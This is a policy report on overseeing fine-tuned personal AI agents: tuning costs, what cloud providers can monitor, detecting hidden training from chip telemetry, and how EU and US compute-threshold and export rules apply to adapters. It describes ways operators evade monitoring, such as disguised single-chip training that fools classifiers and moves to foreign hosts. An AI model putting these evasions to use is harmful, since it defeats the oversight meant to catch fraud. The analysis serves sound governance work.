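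A pool is more practical for light training, because it can process many tokens at once. Each machine sends about 14 kilobytes per token in each direction, so training an adapter on a million tokens would require each one to upload some 29 gigabytes. That takes just over three hours on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. The 320 million tokens of a reinforcement learning run would take about two months, including the time to generate the attempts.

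A few dozen chips from a specialist cloud such as CoreWeave are enough to tune the largest open-weight models, but the agent's owner still depends on a company with a data centre.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Leaving a private model is easier to accept if the open-weight alternative is nearly as good. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which matters to firms that can't or won't use Chinese models.

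Three months is a small gap for most customized agents, and OpenAI's fine-tuning customers should gain from the change. The models they are losing date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best open-weight models are now far better. Customers will still have to retrain their agents, and they will lose anything they relied on in the old model that the new one does differently.

The gap is wider for people who want to run everything at home. Even in four-bit form, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up 1.4 terabytes and would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Tinker offers K3.1 Pro for tuning, so a customer can download an adapter for the best open-weight model, but will need somebody's data centre to run the model.

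### Where the bottleneck lies

No supplier of computing power is a bottleneck for a light personal adapter on a small open-weight model. The owner can train it on a gaming graphics card, rent a chip for a few minutes or use one of several tuning services, and can replace any of these within days. If the agent handles email, the email provider has more power over it than the company that trained it. If Google refused to let the agent into Gmail, running a copy of the adapter on another machine would not restore access.

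Reinforcement learning depends more on data centres, especially for large models. For a model with eight billion weights, a run of 320 million tokens takes about 11 H100-hours by the formula, or four to five days on a gaming card at a tenth of the speed. Real runs can be far less efficient, so weeks or months are more realistic on the gaming card. For a model the size of Kimi K2, the owner needs dozens of data-centre chips for training and a share of a large server to run the agent afterwards. The companies that can supply this hardware are a bottleneck only as a group, because the agent would stop only if they all refused. The tasks and the scoring program may be harder to replace than the chips, especially if they exist only on the tuning service's computers.

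The owner of an agent built on a closed model depends on the model's developer, and getting more chips or switching clouds would not change that. Only the developer can let a customer train the model, and only the developer and its cloud partners can run the trained version. The owner can prepare for losing access by keeping the training data and a set of tests, and by training an adapter for an open-weight model before any notice arrives. A light adapter would cost only a few dollars to train, and the tests would show how much performance the owner would lose by switching.

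## What cloud providers can see and enforce

An owner refused by one company can often switch to another, but a rule that binds every such company is harder to get around. Heim and colleagues propose using cloud providers in this way, as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They had the largest AI developers in mind, so their plan needs some adapting to fit tuned agents.

### The four roles

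As a securer, a cloud provider protects its customers' models and data from theft with locked buildings, network defences and barriers between customers' work. For a tuned agent, it guards the adapter and the emails used to train it. Heim and colleagues think big providers' defences are probably good enough against opportunistic thieves, provided customers also protect their own passwords and access rights. They doubt these defences would stop state-backed hackers.

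Record keeping means storing information about who used the hardware, when and how much. If a customized agent defrauded someone, investigators could use the records to trace the account that had tuned or run it. This role requires the least extra work from providers, because they already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance.

A verifier checks what customers tell it. Heim and colleagues list four things it might check: the customer's identity, the type of job, the amount of computation and, eventually, details such as which data went into training. A tuning service acting as a verifier could also check that the person who uploads an email archive wrote it.

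Cloud providers can enforce rules by restricting or cutting off a customer's access. They can already close an account, but Heim and colleagues found that providers couldn't single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud company that rents chips to a tuning service could therefore cut off the whole service and everyone who depends on it, but would struggle to stop one person's agent.

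The proposal separates verification from enforcement. A provider might suspend a customer because of information from the police, or find a violation and report it without suspending anyone.

### What a provider observes

How much a company sees depends on what it sells.

| Service | What the company can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Account details, payments, chip types and hours, network traffic, power use | The account |
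| Tuning service | The account, the training data, the base model and the finished adapter | A training job, or the release of an adapter |
| Host that runs the agent | The account, the adapter, and the requests and answers | One agent, or one kind of request |
| None, because the owner runs everything at home | Nothing | Nothing |

For the first row, Heim and colleagues drew on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. Customers can fake many of their account details, but chip-hours are much harder to fake because the provider measures them for billing. Customers can alter their power use and traffic, but usually only by making their work slower or more expensive. Providers don't normally inspect code or data, and they design their systems to avoid doing so.

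Some customers rent "bare metal", a machine without any of the provider's management software. The customer controls everything that runs on it, but the provider still controls the network.

To deal with false identities, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from banks, which may commission a report on who really owns a high-risk customer. Such a report is reasonable for the few companies that can afford a leading model, but nobody would commission one for a $4 tuning job.

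The cloud provider may not know that the agent's owner exists. If a tuning service rents 100 chips and trains adapters for 50,000 people, the provider sees one business customer with 100 busy chips, and the tuning service holds the list of names.

Companies that run models for customers can see far more. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented about these services in May 2026. All four count the tokens in each request and can link requests to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded or have nothing kept. Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who first heard about a harmful agent four months after it made its requests would be too late for either log.

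### Telling training from inference

A provider of rented machines can't read its customers' code, so it would have to infer from physical signs whether a chip is training a model or running one. In 2024, there was little evidence that this would work. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that was 95% accurate on data from more than 3,000 AI jobs, but it identified the type of model, not whether the model was being trained or run. They also warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still treated reliable classification from providers' existing data as an open question.

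Low numerical precision is not a reliable sign that a workload is inference rather than training. Training was once thought to need higher precision, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some large models have been trained at low precision. It suggests watching for repeated changes to the weights in memory, a method it estimated would take up to three years to develop.

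Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a powerful data-centre processor. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that the chips already report, such as power use, temperature and memory use. A classifier trained on these readings told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other jobs for training.

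The method works partly because the backward pass in training uses extra energy. Training an adapter requires a smaller backward pass than full fine-tuning, so this signal should be weaker for adapters. The test included 42 ordinary LoRA runs.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised some of the training jobs and tested whether the classifier could recognize disguises it had not seen. It still caught nearly all the jobs that used several chips, but did worse on single-chip jobs. In the hardest case, where someone who had studied the classifier trained an adapter on one chip, it missed more than half of the jobs. The classifier caught each disguise reliably once its training data included examples of that disguise.

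These results come from about 117 chip-hours of work, a tiny amount compared with what a commercial cloud handles in a day. They also depend on the assumption that nobody tampers with the readings, which is fair when the provider controls the machine's operating system but not when it rents out bare metal.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two kinds of work could also grow more alike as the technology changes. Reinforcement learning already combines them.

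### Why small tuning jobs don't stand out

Training an adapter for a small model takes 80 seconds on an H100. That may be long enough for a classifier to recognize the job as training, since Rahman and Tajdari got almost the same accuracy from five seconds of physical readings as from 30. But knowing that a chip is training something doesn't help a provider much, because students, hospitals and shops all train small models, and the readings don't show whether the resulting model will write fraudulent emails.

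Providers also cannot detect the training of one of these small adapters by looking for unusually large customers. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that a former US reporting rule was meant to catch, would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The same number of operations would train about three billion such adapters.

A provider that investigated every small job that looked like training would mostly waste its time. If it misclassified 3% of inference jobs as training, a million inference jobs would produce 30,000 false alarms, on top of the alarms correctly triggered by harmless training. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) advises governments to leave small-scale computing out of such schemes.

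The technology blog Interconnected argues that the customer's identity matters more than the size of the job. A regulator would want to know if a terrorist group ran even a tiny job on an American company's chips. The blog proposes constantly checking providers' customer lists against government sanctions lists. This could work for small jobs too, but the blog acknowledges that banned organizations already hide behind subsidiaries and shell companies.

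Reinforcement learning is easier to notice. The run on Kimi K3 used 64 chips for 12 hours, and a provider could reasonably ask a new customer what such a job was for. But plenty of ordinary research jobs look the same. Finding out what a tuned agent will do requires examining the training data, the adapter or the agent's behaviour, which only the tuning service and the host can do.

### Checks by tuning services and hosts

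Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o generation of models:

1. When a customer submits training data, software scans it for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds too much, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.
2. After training, the software holds simulated conversations with the tuned model to see how often it produces harmful content in the same categories.
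3. If the rate is too high, Microsoft doesn't let the customer deploy the model.

Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check. Microsoft says it keeps only the verdict on whether the model may be deployed and doesn't store training data for these checks.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. OpenAI can also block one end user of a developer's product, for example after suspicious requests about biology or chemistry. An organization that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose access entirely. If a firm's staff all use agents on the same account, one employee's misconduct could therefore end the service for everyone.

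Testing a model after tuning matters because tuning can weaken its safety training. The Stanford institute HAI calls customer tuning fundamentally at odds with the safeguards built into these models. Tuning may also make a model better at a narrow task than its developer expected. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, include such improvements among the reasons why pre-release tests can't reveal everything people will later do with a model.

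The checks Microsoft describes look for harmful text, but an agent can do harm with text that looks innocent. Leaked emails about meetings and invoices would pass the scan, even if the customer wanted to imitate the person who wrote them. To catch this, a tuning service would have to check where the emails came from, perhaps by making customers log in to the mailbox instead of uploading a file. Simulated conversations also don't show what an agent will do when it has access to a calendar and a bank account and can work for several hours.

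A host that runs a downloaded adapter can test it on arrival, filter its answers, limit which tools it uses or suspend it. Filters that run as separate software keep working even if tuning has changed the model's behavior.

Ansari assessed 20 methods for overseeing models in use, including account checks, output filters, limits on the number of requests and rules about which tools an agent may use. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had the basic technology in commercial use. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate if a state-level operator was running the model, because most of the methods rely on the operator to cooperate. These are largely one person's judgements, although a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

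### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection mainly by limiting whom they would monitor. A few corporations would have to disclose how many chips they used, which would reveal little about any individual. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield add that identity checks on direct buyers of large amounts of computing power would hardly affect consumers.

This answer doesn't work for personal agents, because the most useful checks involve scanning people's emails or their conversations with the agent. Ansari, too, considers privacy a bigger problem when a company monitors individual requests than when it monitors training runs. A tuning service can reduce the intrusion by letting software do the scanning and keeping only the result, but customers still have to trust that it does so.

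Confidential computing could make some of that trust unnecessary. The job runs in a sealed part of the chip, which produces a cryptographic proof of selected facts, such as that a model passed a required test. The provider sees the proof but not the data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that these techniques still needed to be fully tested in commercial use. By May 2026, Google and Amazon both offered confidential computing in their clouds. However, Ansari found that none of the four providers had built it into the service through which customers run models.

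Businesses similarly worry about trade secrets. Microsoft says it protects what customers send to a model and what they get back in the same way as their documents and emails. It also says it doesn't share logs with the companies whose models it hosts. A legal duty to report customers would weaken that promise. To limit this, Heim and colleagues would have providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

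### Mistaken blocks

Automatic checks sometimes stop harmless work. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported training a version of GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis. The tuned model passed OpenAI's safety tests, but it failed when the customer trained it again with the same data and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had made an update to prevent this from happening again and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

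Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training data as unsafe without explaining why. Nobody outside the company can check that the data was clean, and a few forum posts don't show how often this happens. But even if a check wrongly rejected only one job in 1,000, running one job a month for each of a billion users would produce a million wrongful rejections a month.

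Heim and colleagues recommend an appeals process, and follow-up questions when a classifier is unsure. They also suggest milder measures than suspension, such as reducing a customer's computing power while the provider investigates. These would suit an agent that someone relies on for work. But appeals need staff, and a service that earns a few dollars from each customer can't afford to spend an hour on each complaint. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock individual end users.

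### Providers that sell rival models

If the law required Amazon, Google and Microsoft to inspect the fine-tuned agents they host, the companies could learn which customers preferred a competitor's model and what those customers used it for. They could also be stricter with those customers than with the ones who use the companies' own models.

Heim and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite problem, in which a cloud company and a model developer hide violations together. This may happen when the cloud company develops the model itself or has invested in the developer, because both sides then gain from rapid progress. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protections and rules that keep the cloud business sufficiently independent of the model business. The same measures could help against a provider that treats its rivals' customers unfairly, provided inspectors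 also looked at whom it had suspended and why.

New duties may also strengthen the biggest companies, because they can spread the cost over more customers. *Interconnected* points out that Microsoft and OpenAI themselves promoted identity checks in the cloud. It still supports these checks, partly because large cloud companies already meet strict rules for the banks they serve. Heim and colleagues would protect smaller providers by applying the rules only to very large jobs and making the tools needed to comply widely available. Rules for personal agents couldn't be limited to very large jobs, because every job would be small.

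### Moving to another host

Heim and colleagues want an international agreement to stop customers from moving to countries with laxer rules. It might be backed by a "club" of countries that sell advanced chips only to members that enforce the rules. Such a club would have some power over reinforcement learning on very large models, but hardly any over light adapters, because a gaming graphics card can train them.

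Some people may avoid hosts by pooling their machines. Ansari points out that some networks already split requests among strangers' machines, so no single operator handles the whole job.

Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still list cloud providers among the places to apply rules. They concede that some of the practical, legal and technical obstacles to their proposals may be impossible to overcome, and they recommend combining several kinds of oversight. For tuned agents, these could include duties on the email services and banks they connect to. These duties would apply wherever the agent ran.

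### Whether to rely on concentration

The case for oversight through the cloud depends on the small number of companies involved. *Interconnected* contrasts the more than 4,000 banks in the United States with the handful of cloud companies that matter for AI. Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so a government could reach most of it through a few companies. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield add that because chips are physical objects, governments can count them and keep them from particular people much more easily than they can data or software.

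According to the same paper, this may not last, because as algorithms and chips improve, any given ability takes less computing power and people can get it without a large data centre. Some specialized models never needed one. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computation of models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Light adapters need so little computation that a limit covering them would apply to almost everyone who trains a model.

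Concentration also makes abuse easier. A government that can get three or four companies to switch off a fraudster's agent can also get them to switch off a journalist's. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield call for limits on what regulators may ask for, a right to challenge decisions in court, and public reports on how officials use their powers.

Relying on a few large providers also conflicts with competition policy. If British and European regulators succeed in making it easier to leave Amazon and Microsoft, a government may have more companies to supervise, and customers will be able to move more easily from a strict provider to a lax one. Applying the same duties to every tuning service and host in the country would remove the advantage of switching between them, but someone could still send a 50-megabyte adapter to a host abroad.

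## Checking whether a law reaches customized agents

A government that wants a tuning service to check, report or suspend a customized agent needs a law that covers the agent or the company behind it. Many recent AI laws apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that triggers a legal duty. American measures on cloud services mostly depend on who rents the chips. Laws on privacy, faulty products and certain uses of AI apply regardless of how much computation went into an agent.

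Each of these laws can be tested against the three worked cases. Training the two light adapters takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a model with 8 billion weights and 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for one with 32 billion active parameters. The reinforcement learning run takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### The European threshold for modified models

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Someone who fine-tunes such a model could in principle become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider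 must then also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If they don't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it, they should use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The lower of these two thresholds is about a million times the computation used for the smaller light adapter, about 260,000 times that used for the larger one and about 550 times that used for the reinforcement learning run.

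If the modifier knows the original figure, they can make the comparison using token counts alone. Pre-training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token and training an adapter takes 4, so an adapter reaches the limit after training on half as many tokens as the base model. For a base model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 7.5 trillion tokens, while the light adapters use one million.

A company that trains heavily could still reach the threshold. If the model with 32 billion active parameters was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original computation is 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed in the worked cases, that takes about 670,000 H100-hours, or $2.7 million at Together AI's late-November price. A coding company that builds its product on an open-weight model might well spend that much. The same company would reach the lower fallback threshold after about 23,000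 hours, or $92,000, so it has good reason to find out how much computation the original model took.

Even then, the new duties are usually light. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that they cover only the modification, such as the data added. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that anything the original provider later does to the model, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, remains part of the same model. A developer that tunes its own model for customers therefore has a strong case that it hasn't created a new one, though it keeps its duties for the original. The summary doesn't settle whether the customer or the developer is the modifier when the customer supplies the data and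 the developer runs the training. The answer makes no difference for a light adapter, because neither would reach the threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The official text is the best place to check the guidelines' status, because Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them 18 July 2026, a year later than the date on the document.

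### Whether any law adds adapters together

The EU and American thresholds apply to the computation behind a single model. Each personal adapter is a separate branch from the same base model and contains none of the computation that went into the others, so their computation isn't added together. This holds even though a billion of the smaller adapters take 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a billion of the larger ones take 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the American thresholds as well.

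The total would count toward the EU limit if all the computation went into one product. Suppose a company other than the original developer trained a single shared adapter on a million tokens from each of a billion people. This would take the same 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 130 times the limit for a model with 8 billion weights pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Even if every retune of one person's adapter counted towards the same total, an owner who retuned the smaller adapter daily would take more than 2,800 years to reach the lower European fallback threshold.

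The AI Act's closest equivalent to adding up is the Commission's power to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria in Annex XIII include how many businesses and end users a model has, so the Commission could designate a small base model because a billion people's agents ran on it. The duties would fall on the provider of the base model, who may have no contact with the people tuning it.

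### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

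New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment signed in March copied California's definition almost word for word. The amendment also removed a second test based on the cost of the computation and a clause on models derived from a frontier model by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. That clause might have applied to owners who replace a closed agent by training a new one on its saved answers, which is a form of distillation.

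These laws are stricter than they first appear because they count the original training run. A light adapter adds almost nothing to the total, but if the base model is already above 10²⁶ operations, the tuned version is too. Read literally, the laws could mean that anyone who trains an adapter for such a model has produced a frontier model of their own.

The wording gives some reason to reject that reading. New York counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That fits a company updating its own model better than someone else adding 50 megabytes to it. The heavier duties also apply only to large developers. New York now defines these by revenue, as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A person with one customized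 agent would not meet that test.

The problem is also rare for now, because few people can download a model that large. By the 6-FLOP rule, a model with 104 billion active parameters, the number listed for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would pass 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on 160 trillion tokens. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, a much more likely amount of training.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Training the smaller light adapter takes almost a billion times fewer operations.

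Both state laws target disasters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the risks the California law is meant to address, including 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, a billion dollars in damage, and a model that escapes its developer's control. An agent that imitates someone's emails to defraud a relative causes harm on a far smaller scale. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

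### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best-known critique of these laws is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Newer small models often outperform much larger old ones. Better data and training after pre-training also add abilities out of proportion to the computation they take. A fixed threshold therefore misses dangerous small models and burdens harmless large ones. Hooker recommends thresholds that change over time and indexes that combine computation with other measures of risk.

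In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds, but only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. After that, they would rely on tests of the model itself. Thresholds suit the first step because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, outsiders can check the figure, and a high threshold affects few developers. The European Commission takes a similar position in its guidelines, which describe training computation as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities and leave room for other measures later.

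Tuned agents strengthen Hooker's case in one respect. Tuning can weaken a model's safety training with little computing power, so the threshold is least informative about the version that someone has made more dangerous. But Heim and Koessler meant their filter to pick out base models, and it still does that.

The totals in these laws also leave out inference, the computation used to run an agent, which is growing. Many systems now do better on hard tasks if they generate more text before they answer, so an owner can make an agent more capable without any training. Over a year, an agent that processes a million tokens a day uses some 180 times as much computation as it took to train its adapter. A lower training threshold still wouldn't count this computation.

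Rules on a base model still affect the customized agents that run on it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to one of its models. Any agent that depended on that model would have stopped working, however its owner had customized it.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

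Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud providers identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The scheme would apply only above a threshold set to catch developers of frontier models, so none of the worked cases would come near it.

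In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a much wider reach. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing power they rented, and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Someone in Brazil who rented one chip from an American cloud company for 80 seconds to train an adapter would have had to prove their identity, but the company would not have had to report them. In January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on which the reporting requirement was based. The identity checks were based on an order from January 2021.

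Congress has considered two narrower measures since then. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that Commerce did not treat cloud computing as an export at the time, and that the bill would let it regulate remote use of controlled chips. The bill wouldn't restrict any customer until Commerce wrote the rules.

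Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports the idea, argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

The Cloud Security Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced it on 30 June 2026, and the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* reports Moolenaar as saying it will require cloud platforms to verify users' identities. But its official title, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), mentions only "exceptions for notifications" to the government about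 certain foreign entities. This suggests the bill removes legal obstacles for companies that choose to report a customer. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) likewise describes it as giving providers tools to flag and report misuse. An analyst should therefore treat it as a voluntary reporting bill.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

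### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect the same day. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, so a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss most of the relevant passages.

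The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

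This threshold measures computing capacity, unlike the training thresholds, so it covers running agents as well as tuning them. The table shows what a Chinese company could do with 750 H100s before its provider needed a licence.

| Use of 750 H100s for a month | Amount |
|---|---|
| Light adapters, 8 billion weights | 24 million |
| Light adapters, 32 billion active parameters | 6 million |
| Reinforcement learning runs | 12,500 |
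| Agents running on the larger model at a million tokens a day, without caching | 400,000 |

The rule therefore hardly limits light tuning, but a Chinese company with millions of active users would soon need more chips to run their agents.

Restricted companies can't easily avoid the rule by using an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers a data centre whose customer, from any country, trains models for restricted companies or supplies models to them. A tuning service in Singapore that used 1,000 H100s to make adapters for Chinese firms could therefore bring the data centre it uses under the rule. The rule counts linked data centres together.

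It is less clear whether a data centre must add together the chips rented by separate restricted customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question open. If it must, 1,000 unrelated Chinese firms renting one H100 each would together put it over the threshold; otherwise, none of them would. Of the measures here, this one comes closest to counting many small users together, although it counts chips rather than adapters.

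The rule amounts to an identity check on data centres' customers. Chip suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and if the data centre can't or won't explain, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

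The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Commerce also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A court might ask why Commerce no longer needs those powers.

The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had never enforced. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the Diffusion Rule had put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the export category for model weights is gone.

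### Nvidia's sales condition

Nvidia has told customers it will not currently sell chips to anyone who leases more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, which cites a November CNBC story based on two unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, citing the Financial Times, adds that Nvidia's sales staff passed on the condition without putting it in an official document, and that it applies worldwide but only to future contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the Financial Times report when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

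Nvidia's condition and the Commerce rule can give opposite results. A cloud provider that leases 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese firms meets Nvidia's condition but exceeds the Commerce threshold more than five times over. A small provider that leases them 400 of its 600 fails Nvidia's condition but stays under the Commerce threshold.

Nvidia's condition places no duty on an agent's owner or the tuning service, and it doesn't affect chips already in use. It does show that rules can be imposed through a chip designer. But Nvidia can change the condition at any time, and customers can't easily appeal to a regulator or court.

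### Laws that apply whatever the computation

The EU classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A light adapter that sorts job applications is therefore likely to be high-risk, while an email assistant trained with a thousand times more computation is not. The Commission's draft guidelines assess connected agents as a single system, so a firm can't avoid the rules by dividing the sorting among several agents. It also can't avoid them by having a person approve each decision.

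Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A firm that fine-tunes an ordinary assistant to choose which job applicants to interview should expect to be responsible for the result. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. An agent that negotiates with a supplier by email would have to identify itself as an AI. If it only drafts messages that its owner reads and sends, the supplier is probably dealing with the owner rather than directly with an AI. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, except for standard edits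 such as grammar corrections. For systems on the market before August, that duty began on 2 December.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of personal data, with an exception for purely personal or household activity. People who train an assistant on their own mailbox at home can probably rely on the exception, but a tuning service can't. The mailbox also contains other people's names, plans and complaints, and in some circumstances those people can demand that the service delete their data.

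Computing power does matter for complying with such a demand. Removing one correspondent from the smaller light adapter means retraining it without their messages, which takes about 80 seconds on an H100. If a provider has trained one shared adapter on a million customers' emails, it has to repeat the whole run or show that no information about that person can still be extracted from the weights. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

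The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who are harmed have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer. Whether an adapter is a substantial modification depends on how much it changes what the product does and the risks it creates, not on its FLOP count. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would help someone whose agent deleted their family photographs, but not a shop whose agent promised too many refunds.

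### The worked cases under each rule

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Light adapters" means both of the smaller worked cases, because no rule treats them differently.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Responsible party | Light adapters | Reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for modified models, enforceable since August 2026 | More than a third of the original training computation | Whoever modifies the model | Not caught | Not caught |
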